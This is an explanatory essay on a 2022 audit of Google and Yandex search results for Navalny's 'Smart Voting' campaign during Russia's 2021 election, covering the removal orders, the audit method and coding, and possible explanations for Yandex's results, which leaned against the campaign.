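# The 2021 audit of Google and Yandex search results on Smart Voting by Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars

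## Smart Voting and the orders to remove it from search

Smart Voting (in Russian, *umnoe golosovanie*) was the tactical voting campaign of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician who was in prison during Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021. Around the time of the election, Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars recorded what the country's two largest search engines, Google and Yandex, returned for the campaign's Russian name. A Moscow court had just ordered both companies to stop using the phrase in search. The researchers examined whether the companies obeyed, what kinds of sources each engine put on its first page, and whether those sources took sides or spread conspiratorial claims about the campaign. Both engines still returned results for the query. Google continued to link to the websites of Navalny's team, while Yandex removed almost all such links and in some cases gave prominence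 to claims of a foreign plot. The study, *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, was published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in March 2022.

### How Smart Voting worked

Navalny and his associates (Team Navalny from here on) started the campaign in 2018 to keep votes against the ruling party, United Russia, from being split among several candidates. Half of the 450 seats in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, are filled from single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose United Russia's candidate takes 35% in a district and three rivals take 25%, 20% and 20%. United Russia wins the seat, but it would lose if just over a quarter of the two weaker rivals' voters switched to the strongest rival.

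The opposition parties did not agree on joint candidates, so Team Navalny addressed voters directly. Voters entered their home address in the app, which named the one candidate most likely to beat United Russia there, as Wijermars and the communications scholar Tetyana Lokot explained in Good Authority's *The Kremlin forced U.S. tech firms to shut down an app* (2021). Team Navalny chose candidates regardless of party or ideology, so 137 of the 225 it recommended in 2021 were Communists, which some of Navalny's sympathisers found hard to accept.

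There was some reason to think Smart Voting worked. Makhortykh and colleagues cite research by the political scientists Grigorii Golosov and Mikhail Turchenko on the 2019 local elections in Saint Petersburg. That year United Russia also fell from 38 to 25 of the 45 seats in Moscow's city assembly, though a summer of mass protest also affected that vote. By 2021 polls showed support for the party falling, and a party that relies on a divided opposition is most vulnerable to coordinated voting when its lead is small.

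Smart Voting was vulnerable because its recommendations had to reach voters before they voted to be of any use. Team Navalny published its list only on 15 September, two days before voting began, so whoever controlled the website, the app and the search results could do a good deal of damage to the campaign in that time.

### Three separate demands

The pressure on the technology companies came by three legal routes:

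1. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator of communications and media, can put a website into the registry of banned sites, the state list of blocked web addresses. Search engines must then delist the site, that is, drop it from their results, but they may go on answering the query.
2. The trademark injunction, an interim court order of 3 September 2021, barred Google and Yandex from using "Smart Voting" as a search keyword.
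3. Roskomnadzor also demanded that Apple and Google remove Navalny's app from their app stores. This had no bearing on search results.

Some news coverage confused the orders. RFE/RL's *Russian Authorities Block Final Access Point To Navalny's 'Smart Voting' Website*, for example, lists Apple among the companies under the injunction, which covered only Google and Yandex.

### The registry of banned sites

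Roskomnadzor blocked the campaign's first web address in December 2018. Team Navalny then moved the site to appspot.com, a domain that belongs to Google, so blocking it risked disrupting Google's services too. That protection had weakened by 2021, according to *The Russian authorities blocked dozens of sites linked to Alexey Navalny*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza. Operators and the state had installed equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic and can single out one site on a shared domain. Vladislav Zdolnikov, who founded a project that monitors Russian blocking, estimated that the authorities could cut off the site for about 80% of Russian users without disrupting other Google services.

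The legal pretext came in June 2021, when a Moscow court declared Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his regional offices "extremist". *Under pressure* (2021), Meduza's chronology of the campaign against Smart Voting, records that Roskomnadzor unsuccessfully asked Google that month to stop supporting the website, then blocked the site with the new equipment on 6 September. Makhortykh and colleagues give the date as 7 September, perhaps because Navalny's chief of staff, Leonid Volkov, announced the loss of the site only late on the 6th.

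Once the address was in the registry, search engines had to remove links to it under a Russian law in force since November 2017. Russian law also requires them to connect to the registry, so links can be removed without anyone reviewing the individual case. Reuters' *Russian search engine delists Navalny's tactical voting site after ban* (2021) reported Yandex's statement of 7 September that the site had disappeared from its results automatically because of Roskomnadzor's designation. Ivan Zhdanov, the foundation's former head, thought Yandex could have resisted harder and told supporters to search with Google.

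Yandex had by then been complying for almost three years. In late October 2018, stories from Grani.ru, a news site that the authorities had blocked in 2014, disappeared from Yandex's news service. Reporters Without Borders' *Leading Russian search engine is removing banned sites from its results* linked this to a law, then about a month old, that allowed fines for search engines that failed to delist banned sites. Yandex had offered no explanation, so this link was an inference, though a reasonable one.

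Google, however, refused to connect to the registry that same autumn, and in December 2018 Roskomnadzor fined it 500,000 roubles (about $7,500). Meduza's *Russia has spent the past two years trying to force Google* (2018) reports, citing sources inside the regulator, that no other search engine had ever been prosecuted for this offence. According to GRATA International's *Google LLC is fined*, Google maintained that it already complied with Russian law. The head of Roskomnadzor replied that his staff could still find banned sites in its results.

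By February 2019, Google had removed around 70% of the links to sites in the registry, according to Interfax's *Google removing 70% of links to websites banned in Russia*, which relayed a report in the newspaper *Vedomosti*. Google staff looked into the grounds for each ban. Meduza's *Google pays 700,000-ruble fine for refusing to filter search results* describes the test slightly differently, as a check of each page against Google's own terms and standards. Under either test, a site could be in the registry and remain in Google's results, which was not meant to be possible at Yandex.

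The fines kept rising, from 700,000 roubles in 2019 to 1.5 million in May 2020 and 3 million in December 2020. When the December fine was imposed, Roskomnadzor complained that Google still left about 30% of banned links in place, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines Google for Failing To Remove Banned Content*. That was the same share as in early 2019. The figure supports the regulator's case and nobody outside seems to have checked it, but if it is roughly right, two years of fines had made no difference. The fines may have been too small to matter. A fifth, of 3.5 million roubles, followed in May 2021 and brought the total to 9.2 million, or about $125,000.

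Makhortykh and colleagues drew on Google's Transparency Report, which publishes how many removal requests the company receives from each state and how often it acts on them. Russia sent more than any other country, and its requests concerning web search had grown particularly since the second half of 2020. Google was granting a rising share of Russia's requests across all its services, which makes it harder to describe the company as simply resisting. It granted around 40% of Turkey's requests and close to none of China's.

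The three researchers point out two possible explanations for this. Google may have become more willing to comply, or Russia may have begun to send requests that were easier to grant because a higher proportion concerned plainly illegal content. The published numbers don't distinguish between these explanations. More than 90% of the Russian requests concerned copyright, and there is no way to tell how many of those had a political purpose.

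### The trademark injunction

The case of Woolintertrade, a wool company, suggests that an intellectual property claim can serve a political purpose. On 29 June 2021, the company applied to register "Smart Voting" as a trademark, with a logo identical to Team Navalny's. It received the registration on 27 July, although the patent office estimates that the procedure takes six months to a year. The company then sued Google and Yandex. On 3 September, the Moscow Arbitration Court, which hears commercial disputes, granted it an interim measure against each of them while the case was pending.

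Meduza's *The men behind a patent dispute with Navalny's 'Smart Vote' initiative* (2021) summarises BBC Russia's findings on the firm. A retired tax police officer founded it in Dagestan. Its current owner, Abdula Umarov, previously owned a slaughterhouse whose registration papers gave the phone number of a serving Interior Ministry official, who denied knowing of the business. Umarov said he had acted "on a whim" and would not say whether the lawsuit was a favour to the government. The police connection is weak evidence of a political motive. The speed of the trademark registration and the court order that soon followed, two weeks before an election, are much stronger evidence, and Makhortykh and colleagues state without qualification that the case was politically motivated.

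The order was unclear about what the companies had to do. It banned "the use of the 'Smart Voting' designation in search results" of each company's engine "as one of the search keywords". But users type the keywords, and web page owners write most of the words that appear in results. On a broad reading, the engines had to return an empty page to anyone who entered the phrase. On a narrower reading, they had to remove the two words from titles and excerpts, or stop selling the phrase to advertisers, which is a more common reason for trademark owners to sue. Journalists also described the order differently. Meduza wrote of a ban on displaying the phrase, whereas the state news agency TASS wrote of a ban on creating a list of results for the query.

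Yandex said it was "completely unclear" what the court required and announced an appeal. Google made no comment. Makhortykh and colleagues think the broad reading was technically implausible because search companies know how to filter out particular websites, everywhere or only for narrow queries such as a person's name under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but suppressing every result for a phrase is a different task.

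The injunction covered results for the query "Smart Voting", while the registry covered the campaign's website. A company could therefore blank the query and still show the website to somebody who searched for Navalny's name. Yandex delisted the website but still answered "Smart Voting" with a full page of news reports and blogs, so the researchers treat its removals as compliance with the registry more than with the injunction. Their headline finding that neither engine complied is true only of the trademark injunction.

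Bailiffs tried to enforce the injunction against Google on the evening of 13 September. They came to the company's Moscow office and found a single employee, who phoned a lawyer. According to Meduza's *Court marshals visit Google's Moscow office in connection with injunction* (2021), the lawyer told them that the office belonged to a Russian subsidiary, but the court's claims concerned the American company Google LLC.

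### The app and the candidate lists

Roskomnadzor based its demand about the app on the extremism ruling, not the trademark. On 19 August it ordered Apple and Google to remove the app, which was named after Navalny and included the Smart Voting function. The next day it began to block the app's connections inside Russia. Makhortykh and colleagues date the restriction to 23 August, by which time many users could no longer get updates. The app stayed in both stores. On 2 September the regulator threatened the companies with fines and hinted at criminal charges, including election interference.

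Both companies gave in on 17 September, the first day of voting. Officials had threatened to imprison Google's local employees, a person close to the company told Fortune (2021). Miller and Menn (2022) gave more detail the following March in a *Washington Post* article, *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown*. According to AppleInsider's retelling, *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps*, agents went to the homes of both companies' Moscow executives and gave them 24 hours to remove the app or face prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents came to the room. The app was gone within hours. Much of this depends on unnamed sources, but the accounts agree, and they explain why Google yielded here after years of paying fines over search. Its subsidiary's separate legal identity had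 been enough to send bailiffs away, but it did not protect an executive whom security agents could threaten at home.

Google went further during the voting. On 18 September, by the reckoning of the digital rights group Access Now, it blocked documents and videos in which Team Navalny had published its recommended candidates. There were two Google Docs and two YouTube videos, and Navalny's allies said that Google had acted on requests from Roskomnadzor, as The Moscow Times' *Google Blocks Russian Opposition Voting Recommendations* (2021) reported. Team Navalny quickly put up new copies. (Some Russian telecom operators had cut off Google Docs altogether for a time on 15 and 16 September, but that was not Google's doing.)

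By the last day of voting, 19 September, Google had removed the app and blocked lists of candidates on two of its services, but its search engine still gave Russian users a link to the Smart Voting website.

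## How the audit worked and what each engine returned

The researchers used an agent-based audit, in which software imitates a person using a search engine and records the results. Software can search at the same times every day with an empty search history, which human volunteers can't easily do. Past searches therefore can't explain differences between results pages.

### One round of collection

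Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) describe the audit procedure in *Appendix for "A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies"*. At a set time, a browser-testing tool called Selenium opened a copy of Firefox with no cookies or history. The browser connected through a VPN, which relayed its traffic through another server and gave it an IP address in Saint Petersburg. It then went to Yandex and Google, entered "умное голосование" ("Smart Voting"), saved the first page of results from each and closed.

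Search engines adjust their results to a user's earlier behaviour and location. To keep both constant, the researchers started every round with a clean browser and used location-lookup services to check that the IP address stayed in Saint Petersburg. They preferred Firefox because neither Google nor Yandex makes it, and because it ran more stably than Chrome. They saved only the first page of results because few people look further. The query was the phrase named in the trademark injunction.

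The software never clicked on a result, so the audit recorded which links a user would have seen but not whether they worked. Google returned links to the Smart Voting website, but Roskomnadzor had blocked the site a few days earlier, and many people in Russia would have needed a VPN to open it.

### The size of the sample

Makhortykh and colleagues collected search results from 10 to 20 September. They call 20 September the last voting day, but the polls closed on the 19th, so the final day's results came too late to affect anyone's vote. The start date matters more because Yandex had delisted the campaign's website by 7 September. The researchers could therefore record that the site was missing but not what had taken its place.

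They planned four rounds a day, or 44 over the 11 days. Technical problems, including a change in the code of Google's results page, cost them three rounds on 14 September, one on the 16th and two on the 19th. That left 38. Each round could yield up to ten organic results from each engine, meaning ranked links without advertisements, information panels or suggested questions:

38 rounds × 2 engines × 10 links = 760 links

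The researchers collected only 731 links because an engine sometimes showed fewer than ten to make room for panels and suggested questions. These links led to only 119 different pages, so each page appeared about six times on average.

This makes the daily percentages coarse. On a full day each engine returned about 40 links, so one link accounted for 2.5 percentage points. On 14 September, which had a single round, one link accounted for about ten. Even on a full day, a page that stayed in the results for all four rounds was counted four times and moved the day's figure by ten points. Small changes from one day to the next therefore mean very little, and differences between the engines that lasted the whole period are much better evidence.

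The researchers also could not measure how much the results varied by chance. Two of them had done so in an earlier audit of five search engines, *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2021). In that audit, they ran 12 agents per engine in each location in March 2021 and six in May. All the agents entered the same queries at the same time, so any differences between agents on one engine came from the engine itself. Yandex blocked many of these agents as suspected bots, which left gaps in the data. The Smart Voting audit's total of 731 links is only enough for one results page per engine in each round. If a link appeared once and then vanished, no one can tell from the data whether the engine had changed how it treated the site or had merely shuffled its results.

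### How the coders classified the pages

Two coders, both fluent in Russian and familiar with Russian politics, worked through the 119 pages independently. They first recorded whether a page had anything to do with Smart Voting and what type it was: news media, blog, social media, reference site (such as Wikipedia) or political campaign. For the relevant pages they then made two further judgements:

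- **Stance:** whether the page argued for Smart Voting, argued against it or was neutral.
- **Conspiratorial claims:** whether the page promoted such claims, debunked them, mentioned them without taking a side or left them out. A claim counted as conspiratorial if it made Smart Voting part of a secret plan by domestic or foreign actors to interfere in the elections.

The researchers give the Kremlin as one example of a domestic actor. A page arguing that Smart Voting was secretly a Kremlin project would therefore also have counted as "conspiratorial", so the label does not simply mean "pro-government".

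The coders always agreed about relevance and page type, but they disagreed about stance on 24 of the 119 pages and about conspiratorial claims on 26. They settled these cases by discussion. The researchers report agreement of 80% and 78%, but these figures overstate the coding's reliability because some of the agreement would have happened by chance. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, point out that two people who sort items into two categories without knowing what they are looking for will agree half the time. They advise against reporting percentage agreement alone, and in their own work they accepted a variable on that measure only if agreement was 90% or higher.

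The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, explain as the proportion of agreement left once chance agreement is out of the picture:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Calculating Pe requires knowing how often the coders used each category, so the following figures are an illustration based on assumed shares, not results from the study.

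If both coders judged 50% of pages neutral, 25% favourable and 25% critical, they would agree by chance on 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of pages. Observed agreement was 95 out of 119, or 79.8%, which would give a kappa of about 0.68. For conspiratorial claims, if 75% of pages contained none, 16% promoted them and 9% mentioned them neutrally, chance agreement would rise to about 60%, because two coders who usually answer "none" will often match. Kappa would then fall to about 0.46.

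The second figure depends heavily on the assumed 75/16/9 split, which comes from Google's links on one day. Yandex returned a larger share of pages with conspiratorial claims. If only half of the pages were free of them, with 35% promoting and 15% mentioning them, the same 26 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.64. Lombard and colleagues allow a lower threshold for kappa than for percentage agreement, so the stance coding is probably good enough for broad comparisons, but the coding of conspiratorial claims looks weaker.

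Even a few disputed pages can also matter, because a page that stayed in Yandex's results throughout would make up about a tenth of all the links Yandex returned, and its label would affect every day's figures.

### Which sources each engine showed

Both engines returned results for the query in every round. News media made up the largest group of links on each, and reference sites had a similar share. Otherwise the two results pages looked quite different.

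Google consistently linked to Team Navalny's sites, including the blocked main website. Yandex did so only once, on 13 September, when it returned a link to the Smart Voting website in a single round. The researchers attributed this to the random variation that search engines introduce to test different rankings. That is plausible, but with one page per round they could not check it.

Blogs made up 20% to 40% of Yandex's links and hardly any of Google's. They usually belonged to anonymous individuals, many of whom repeated pro-Kremlin arguments. Google returned more pages from social media such as Facebook and YouTube, and most of these belonged to Team Navalny.

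Makhortykh and colleagues also found that Google favoured news outlets less dependent on the state, such as the BBC and the Russian business outlet RBC, while Yandex favoured outlets closer to the Kremlin, such as TASS and the television channel REN TV. The coding scheme had no category for ownership, so the shares for "news media" do not show this difference, and the evidence for it is less exact than the evidence on blogs or campaign sites.

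Makhortykh and colleagues published percentages rather than link counts for Google's results on 11 September. The only total up to 40 that fits all the percentages is 32 links, or eight in each of the four rounds.

| Google, 11 September | Share of links | Links |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of page** | | |
| News media | 53% | 17 |
| Smart Voting's own sites | 22% | 7 |
| Social media | 12% | 4 |
| Reference sites | 12% | 4 |
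| **Stance** | | |
| Neutral | 62% | 20 |
| Favourable | 34% | 11 |
| Critical | 3% | 1 |
| **Conspiratorial claims** | | |
| None | 75% | 24 |
| Promoted | 16% | 5 |
| Mentioned without taking a side | 9% | 3 |

### Stance towards Smart Voting

Over the whole period, about half of each engine's links led to neutral pages. Almost all of Google's other links were favourable. On Yandex, critical pages consistently outnumbered favourable ones, and the favourable share never rose above 30%.

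Yandex users could still find some pages that argued for the campaign, but they could not find the campaign's own website, which voters needed to get a recommendation.

The critical pages on Yandex made several arguments. In an August 2020 post on the site 7x7, one writer called Smart Voting a manipulation meant to deprive citizens of their vote. REN TV warned on 9 September that the authorities or others could easily identify the project's users. On 14 September the newspaper *Novye Izvestiia* explained why members of the opposition objected to Smart Voting, and its headline quoted one view that voting for the Communists was immoral. Some of Navalny's own sympathisers had the same difficulty with the list, so a critical page was not always pro-Kremlin. The stance figures are therefore a better measure of what Yandex's users read about Smart Voting than of which side the writers supported.

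The favourable pages Google returned included independent media's opinion pieces endorsing the campaign and articles linking to its lists of candidates.

### Conspiratorial claims

The best-known claim was that the Pentagon was behind Smart Voting. On 11 September, Russian Foreign Ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova told the state station Radio Rossii that the app was "connected in one way or another with the Pentagon", as The New Daily (2021) reported. REN TV published the statement the same day, and the researchers cite its article among the conspiratorial pages. The political scientist Tatyana Stanovaya thought Zakharova was trying to turn Smart Voting into a matter of national security, which would justify further measures against it.

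Three days later, according to Current Time's *Russia's War On 'Smart Voting' Becomes War On Alleged U.S. Interference*, an anonymous column in the newspaper *Kommersant* quoted a "diplomatic source" who said that Roman Rubanov, the developer of the iPhone app, now worked for Momentus, a Californian space-transport company. Its chief executive and two other senior figures had held posts at the Pentagon. Rubanov's later job is not evidence of who commissioned the app, and he responded with a joke picture of himself digging a hole beside the "State Dept." and some "reptiloids". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia had given the American ambassador serious evidence of interference, but the ministry had not made any of it public. If the theory were true, the Pentagon would also have backed a list made up mostly of Communist candidates.

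Makhortykh and colleagues also consider it conspiratorial to claim that Smart Voting aimed to harm Russian voters. They cite a report by the news site Lenta on remarks by Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Praises Apple-Google Takedown of Navalny Apps* (2021) quotes Peskov as calling the project "another absolutely provocative attempt that actually harms voters". This remark is hostile but doesn't allege a secret plan, so a coder could reasonably label it ordinary criticism. Borderline cases like this may explain some of the coders' 26 disagreements.

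Such claims appeared on both engines. Google mostly returned pages that did not mention them, while Yandex gave more prominence to pages that promoted them, usually from pro-Kremlin outlets such as TASS and REN TV. Established news organisations repeated the claims because they came from senior officials. An engine that ranks established media highly would therefore return them even if its ranking did not favour conspiracy theories.

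On 11 September, five of Google's links led to pages that promoted conspiratorial claims, but only one led to a page critical of Smart Voting. So the coders had judged at least four of the five pages neutral or favourable. These were most likely news reports that relayed an official's accusation without comment, perhaps the one Zakharova made that day. Readers would see the accusation either in such a report or in an article that argues for a foreign plot, but the two are very different, and the "promoted" category seems to include both.

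Urman and colleagues had used almost the same categories for six English-language queries, such as "flat earth" and "9/11", with agents in the United States and Britain. Yandex, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo all consistently returned pages promoting conspiracy theories, while Google did not. Some of Yandex's difference from Google in the Smart Voting audit may therefore have nothing to do with Russian politics.

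### Whether Google was biased too

Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that Yandex's results were biased against Smart Voting and Google's in favour of it. The conclusion about Google depends a good deal on how one counts the campaign's own sites.

People who search for an organisation by name often want its website, and a search engine that fails to show it has done its job badly. On 11 September, 34% of Google's links were favourable, but 22% of its links led to Smart Voting's own sites. If the coders judged all of those sites favourable, as seems almost certain, only 4 of the other 25 links were favourable and 1 was critical.

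The four favourable pages that Google returned on 11 September may all have been Team Navalny's own. Google returned exactly four social media links that day, and most of the social media pages it showed over the period belonged to the campaign. If all four did, and the coders judged them favourable, then Google returned no favourable pages by anyone else that day, and the other 21 links were 20 neutral pages and one critical one. The published figures are consistent with this but do not confirm it.

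The calculation covers one day near the start, when Google returned a larger share of neutral pages than it did later. The case for bias is probably stronger for the following week, when independent media endorsed the campaign and linked to its candidates. Some of that coverage is hard to classify, because an article telling readers where to find the list Team Navalny published on 15 September helped the campaign but was also ordinary election news.

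A fairer comparison would leave Team Navalny's own pages out of both engines' results. Google's favourable share on 11 September then falls to 16% at most, well within Yandex's range for the period. The remaining difference is in critical pages. Google returned one that day, while on Yandex they outnumbered favourable pages throughout.

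## Why Google and Yandex returned different results

The audit recorded a difference between the two engines but could not identify its cause. Makhortykh and colleagues began collecting after both the trademark injunction and the delisting, so they have no results from before either event, and their data fit several explanations. If anonymous blogs already took up a third of Yandex's first page in August, neither the court nor Roskomnadzor put them there. If the blogs only appeared in September, the delisting may have made room for them, or somebody at Yandex may have changed something.

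Google's results can't serve as the missing baseline, because the two engines rank pages differently and would return different results for many queries even without censorship. The closest thing to a baseline is earlier research, cited in the study, that found no substantive difference in the sources the two engines selected. But that research covered searches about past events in Russia, not a campaign in progress. The study also used a single query, so it can't show whether Yandex treated "Smart Voting" differently from, for example, the name of an opposition party.

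The results may have differed because of automatic delisting, a shortage of independent pages, a ranking system that favours popular or well-optimised pages, or manual editing. More than one of these explanations may be true, and audits of other queries help to distinguish between them.

### Automatic delisting

Yandex said the site dropped out of its results automatically once Roskomnadzor banned it. This explanation fits the timing and the site's almost complete absence.

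The absence of the campaign's own sites does not explain the rest of Yandex's page. Those sites held about two places in ten on Google on 11 September. If Yandex had started with a similar page and lost those two links, it would have kept eight mostly neutral links and had two places to fill. Instead, blogs alone took two to four places on Yandex, and critical pages outnumbered favourable ones throughout.

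The ban on the website also does not explain why Yandex showed none of Team Navalny's Facebook and YouTube pages. Russia had not blocked either platform in 2021, though Roskomnadzor may have added individual pages to the registry. Yandex does not seem to rank social media low generally. In the conspiracy-theory audit by Urman and colleagues, it returned a higher share of social media links than any other engine, although that audit used English queries.

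Yandex delists sites by location, which makes it possible to distinguish delisting from ranking. In March 2022 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, compared Yandex searches from Russian and American IP addresses in *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users*. A search for "Facebook.com" returned nothing in Russia and 932,000 results in the United States. Yandex showed American users the news sites it hid from Russians, but ranked them lower than Google did. The law can't directly explain that lower ranking, since Yandex was free to show the sites to American users.

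BBC Monitoring, which follows foreign media for the broadcaster, made a similar comparison between June and October 2022. Its staff ran dozens of searches in Russian about the war, changing the engine and the apparent location. The BBC's *Ukraine war* (2022) reported the following pattern:

| | Address in Russia | Address in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| **Yandex** | Pro-Kremlin sources, with only occasional independent reporting | Pro-Kremlin sources still dominant, with the odd independent one |
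| **Google** | Pro-Kremlin outlets mixed with some independent and Western ones | More independent sources |

Searching from a British IP address avoids the Russian delisting but hardly changed Yandex's results, so most of the difference between the engines must come from something else. The individual results also resemble those for Smart Voting. For "Bucha", the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians, three of Yandex's top nine links led to anonymous blog posts denying Russian responsibility, and the other six contained no independent reporting.

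The BBC gave counts for only a few searches, and a year of war and censorship separates those searches from the election. Blocking can also affect ranking indirectly. People in Russia who cannot open a site stop clicking on it and linking to it, which may lower its ranking everywhere, including in London.

### The supply of independent pages

A search engine can only rank what is on the web. Alexei Sokirko, a former Yandex developer, told the BBC that the authorities "can cleanse the results completely" by blocking sites, and that the Kremlin also spends heavily on producing its own content. The digital rights group Roskomsvoboda estimated that Russia blocked nearly 7,000 websites, including major independent media, in the first six months of the war.

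This explanation fits 2022 much better than September 2021, because most of that blocking came after the invasion. Google, queried from the same Saint Petersburg address in the same rounds, returned BBC and RBC reports and opinion pieces from independent outlets. So the pages existed, and Yandex either ranked them lower or left them out. By then the state had begun to label critical newsrooms "foreign agents", which hurt them financially, but it had not yet removed them from the Russian web.

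The other half of Sokirko's point could well apply to 2021. If there were more pro-Kremlin pages about Smart Voting, Yandex would have had more of them to choose from, but so would Google.

### Clicks, optimisation and quality

Nick Boyle, a search specialist, told the BBC that Yandex takes user behaviour into account, so visits to a site can raise its position. If many Russians prefer pages that flatter their government, those pages rise and then attract more clicks because more people see them. Google said its search does not work this way. That denial calls for some caution because Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the 2023 US antitrust trial that the company's ranking uses records of what people click.

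Smart Voting may have been especially exposed to this kind of feedback. Supporters who followed Ivan Zhdanov's advice to search with Google stopped clicking on Yandex's results, so people less sympathetic to the campaign had more influence over which pages were popular there. Nobody has measured this effect, and it may have been tiny.

People outside Yandex can also influence its search rankings without help from anyone at the company. Guido Ampollini and Mykhailo Orlov of the marketing firm GA Agency thought much of the pro-Kremlin content the BBC found was carefully tailored to Yandex's algorithm. One obscure news site that ranked well had a large number of possibly artificial links from other websites.

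A more basic possibility is that Yandex's ranking does little to filter out unreliable pages on any subject. The best evidence for this comes from Urman and colleagues, who ran six queries on five search engines. Coders sorted the 375 different pages returned, and Yandex had the highest proportion that promoted conspiracy theories. The Moscow Times put that proportion at around 65%, compared with almost none on Google and between 25% and 40% on the other three engines. Yandex also had the highest share of websites devoted to conspiracy theories and returned no scientific sources.

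The Kremlin has no obvious interest in promoting the flat earth theory, though it may have one in the results for "George Soros", another of the queries, since Russia banned Soros's foundation in 2015. Other search engines also promoted conspiracy theories. For "flat earth" and "illuminati", between a quarter and half of the results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo did so. Google was the exception, which the researchers attribute to its deliberate efforts against misinformation. Its guidelines for the people who rate its results use a 9/11 conspiracy theory as an example. On this reading, Google and Yandex returned different results in September 2021 partly because Google had invested in quality ranking and Yandex hadn't.

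This may not apply to Smart Voting. Yandex has few users who search in English from America or Britain, and it probably has much less information about which pages are good for those searches. Its Russian results could be considerably better.

The conspiratorial pages also came from different sources. In the English audit they came mainly from social media and specialist websites, with very few from news media. In the Smart Voting audit they usually came from TASS, REN TV and similar outlets. Weak quality ranking is therefore a good explanation for anonymous blogs on Yandex's first page, but a much less convincing one for why Yandex favoured TASS where Google favoured the BBC.

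Yandex may also have had a commercial reason to show blogs. Until 2022 it owned Zen, a platform where anyone could publish. The study does not identify the platforms that hosted the blogs, so it is unclear whether Yandex was promoting its own service.

### Editing by hand

Yandex told the BBC that there was no "human interference" in its ranking. Several specialists agreed that large-scale manipulation from inside the company was unlikely because it would be too complicated. But they were talking about the many queries related to a war, and changing the results for one phrase for two weeks would be much easier.

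Yandex had tools for altering search results. In January 2023 somebody published parts of its source code, which Meduza examined in *A window into Yandex's censorship* (2023). A component called ImgPatch rewrote image and video queries before the engine answered them. Developers used it most often to keep out pornography, and next most often to stop pictures of Vladimir Putin from appearing in searches for insults such as "grandpa in his bunker". Yandex admitted that its developers had sometimes corrected services with "crutches", or hasty fixes, instead of algorithms. The use of ImgPatch is consistent with the wording of Yandex's denial to the BBC, because it changed the query and not the ranking.

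The leak still reveals little about Smart Voting. ImgPatch handled pictures and videos, not web pages, and Meduza could not establish when the rules about Putin came into force. The leak also contained 1,922 ranking factors, according to MediaPost's *Yandex Source Code Leaked, Racial Slurs Found In Document*, but the files were taken in July 2022, ten months after the election. The ranking may have changed in between, so the list can't show how Yandex treated one phrase in September 2021.

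An earlier incident shows how hard it is to infer intent from bad search results. In April 2020, some users who searched for "Navalny" saw a block of "trending" items that were overwhelmingly hostile to him. Meduza's *Yandex says its experimental search results trashing Alexey Navalny were 'a mistake'* (2020) reports the company's explanation that an experimental feature drew on headlines, videos and user comments, and that some queries had so few comments that a single one could reach the results page. Yandex called it a "product error" and withdrew the feature. The explanation may be true, but a company that had manipulated the results deliberately would give the same one.

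The Smart Voting results do not look hand-edited. Up to 30% of Yandex's links on a given day led to favourable pages, and an editor would be unlikely to miss that many on a page of ten results. Someone could have made a lighter change, such as ranking a few outlets lower, without the audit detecting it.

### Whether the gap follows politics

If Yandex's results differed from Google's only because its ranking system was weaker, the gap should stay roughly the same over time, but if political pressure matters, the gap should widen when the authorities have most to lose. Kravets and Toepfl (2021), in *Gauging reference and source bias over time*, could check this with 30,471 results from both companies' web and news searches. They collected the results for nine queries over the twenty months after the anti-corruption protests of 26 March 2017.

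Yandex referred users to fewer websites with information about the protests than Google did, and to fewer that regularly criticised Russia's leadership. In the first week, the share of web results with information about the protests was 23 percentage points lower on Yandex than on Google, and over the remaining period it was 7 points lower.

The law requiring search engines to automatically delist banned sites took effect only in November 2017, so it can't have caused the gap in that first week in spring, when Yandex was already showing people less about an opposition protest.

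Political pressure is the natural explanation, but a delay in ranking new pages could produce a similar curve. If Yandex took longer than Google to rank them, it would miss more in the first week of any event and catch up later. Two other results may be signs of this delay. When DFRLab searched Yandex for images of Ukraine three weeks into the war, none of the first fifteen dated from 2022, and one of the critical pages in the Smart Voting audit was a blog post from August 2020. Comparing the two engines on a non-political event, such as an earthquake or a football final, would help to separate the effects of political pressure and slow ranking.

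Evidence from ordinary searches is also mixed. Erhardt and Khanna (2023), in *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?*, ran Google's trending Russian queries through both engines from December 2021 to March 2022, starting less than three months after the election. Six state-controlled outlets supplied 7.74% of Google's first-page results and only 3.73% of Yandex's. But Google showed more news of every kind. The BBC, Forbes and three outlets the researchers classed as independent Russian media appeared 3.45 times as often on Google as on Yandex. Results from the state outlets outnumbered results from these five by about four to one on Google and seven to one on Yandex.

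Yandex showed less news overall, which left more room for blogs, and the news it did show leaned further towards the state. State media did not fill its results for every search, however. Together with the 2017 results, this makes it unlikely that poor ranking alone explains the September 2021 results. The most likely explanation is that delisting removed the campaign's site, weak ranking let in the blogs, and some form of political influence affected the choice of news outlets. Whether that influence came through pressure on the company, clicks or search optimisation remains unknown.

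### Masked censorship

Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that selectively removing links can be a form of "masked censorship", a less intrusive way of filtering out unwanted information. A full page of results for "Smart Voting" looks normal even without the campaign's website, and users who do not know the site exists have no reason to look elsewhere. A blank page would have made the filtering obvious to every user.

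The term fits the delisting well whatever Yandex's motives were, because the state ordered the removal. But the censorship was less hidden than the term implies if Yandex told users that links were missing. The Smart Voting study does not mention such a notice. In March 2022, DFRLab found that Yandex showed one to Russian users for certain searches, citing legal requirements.

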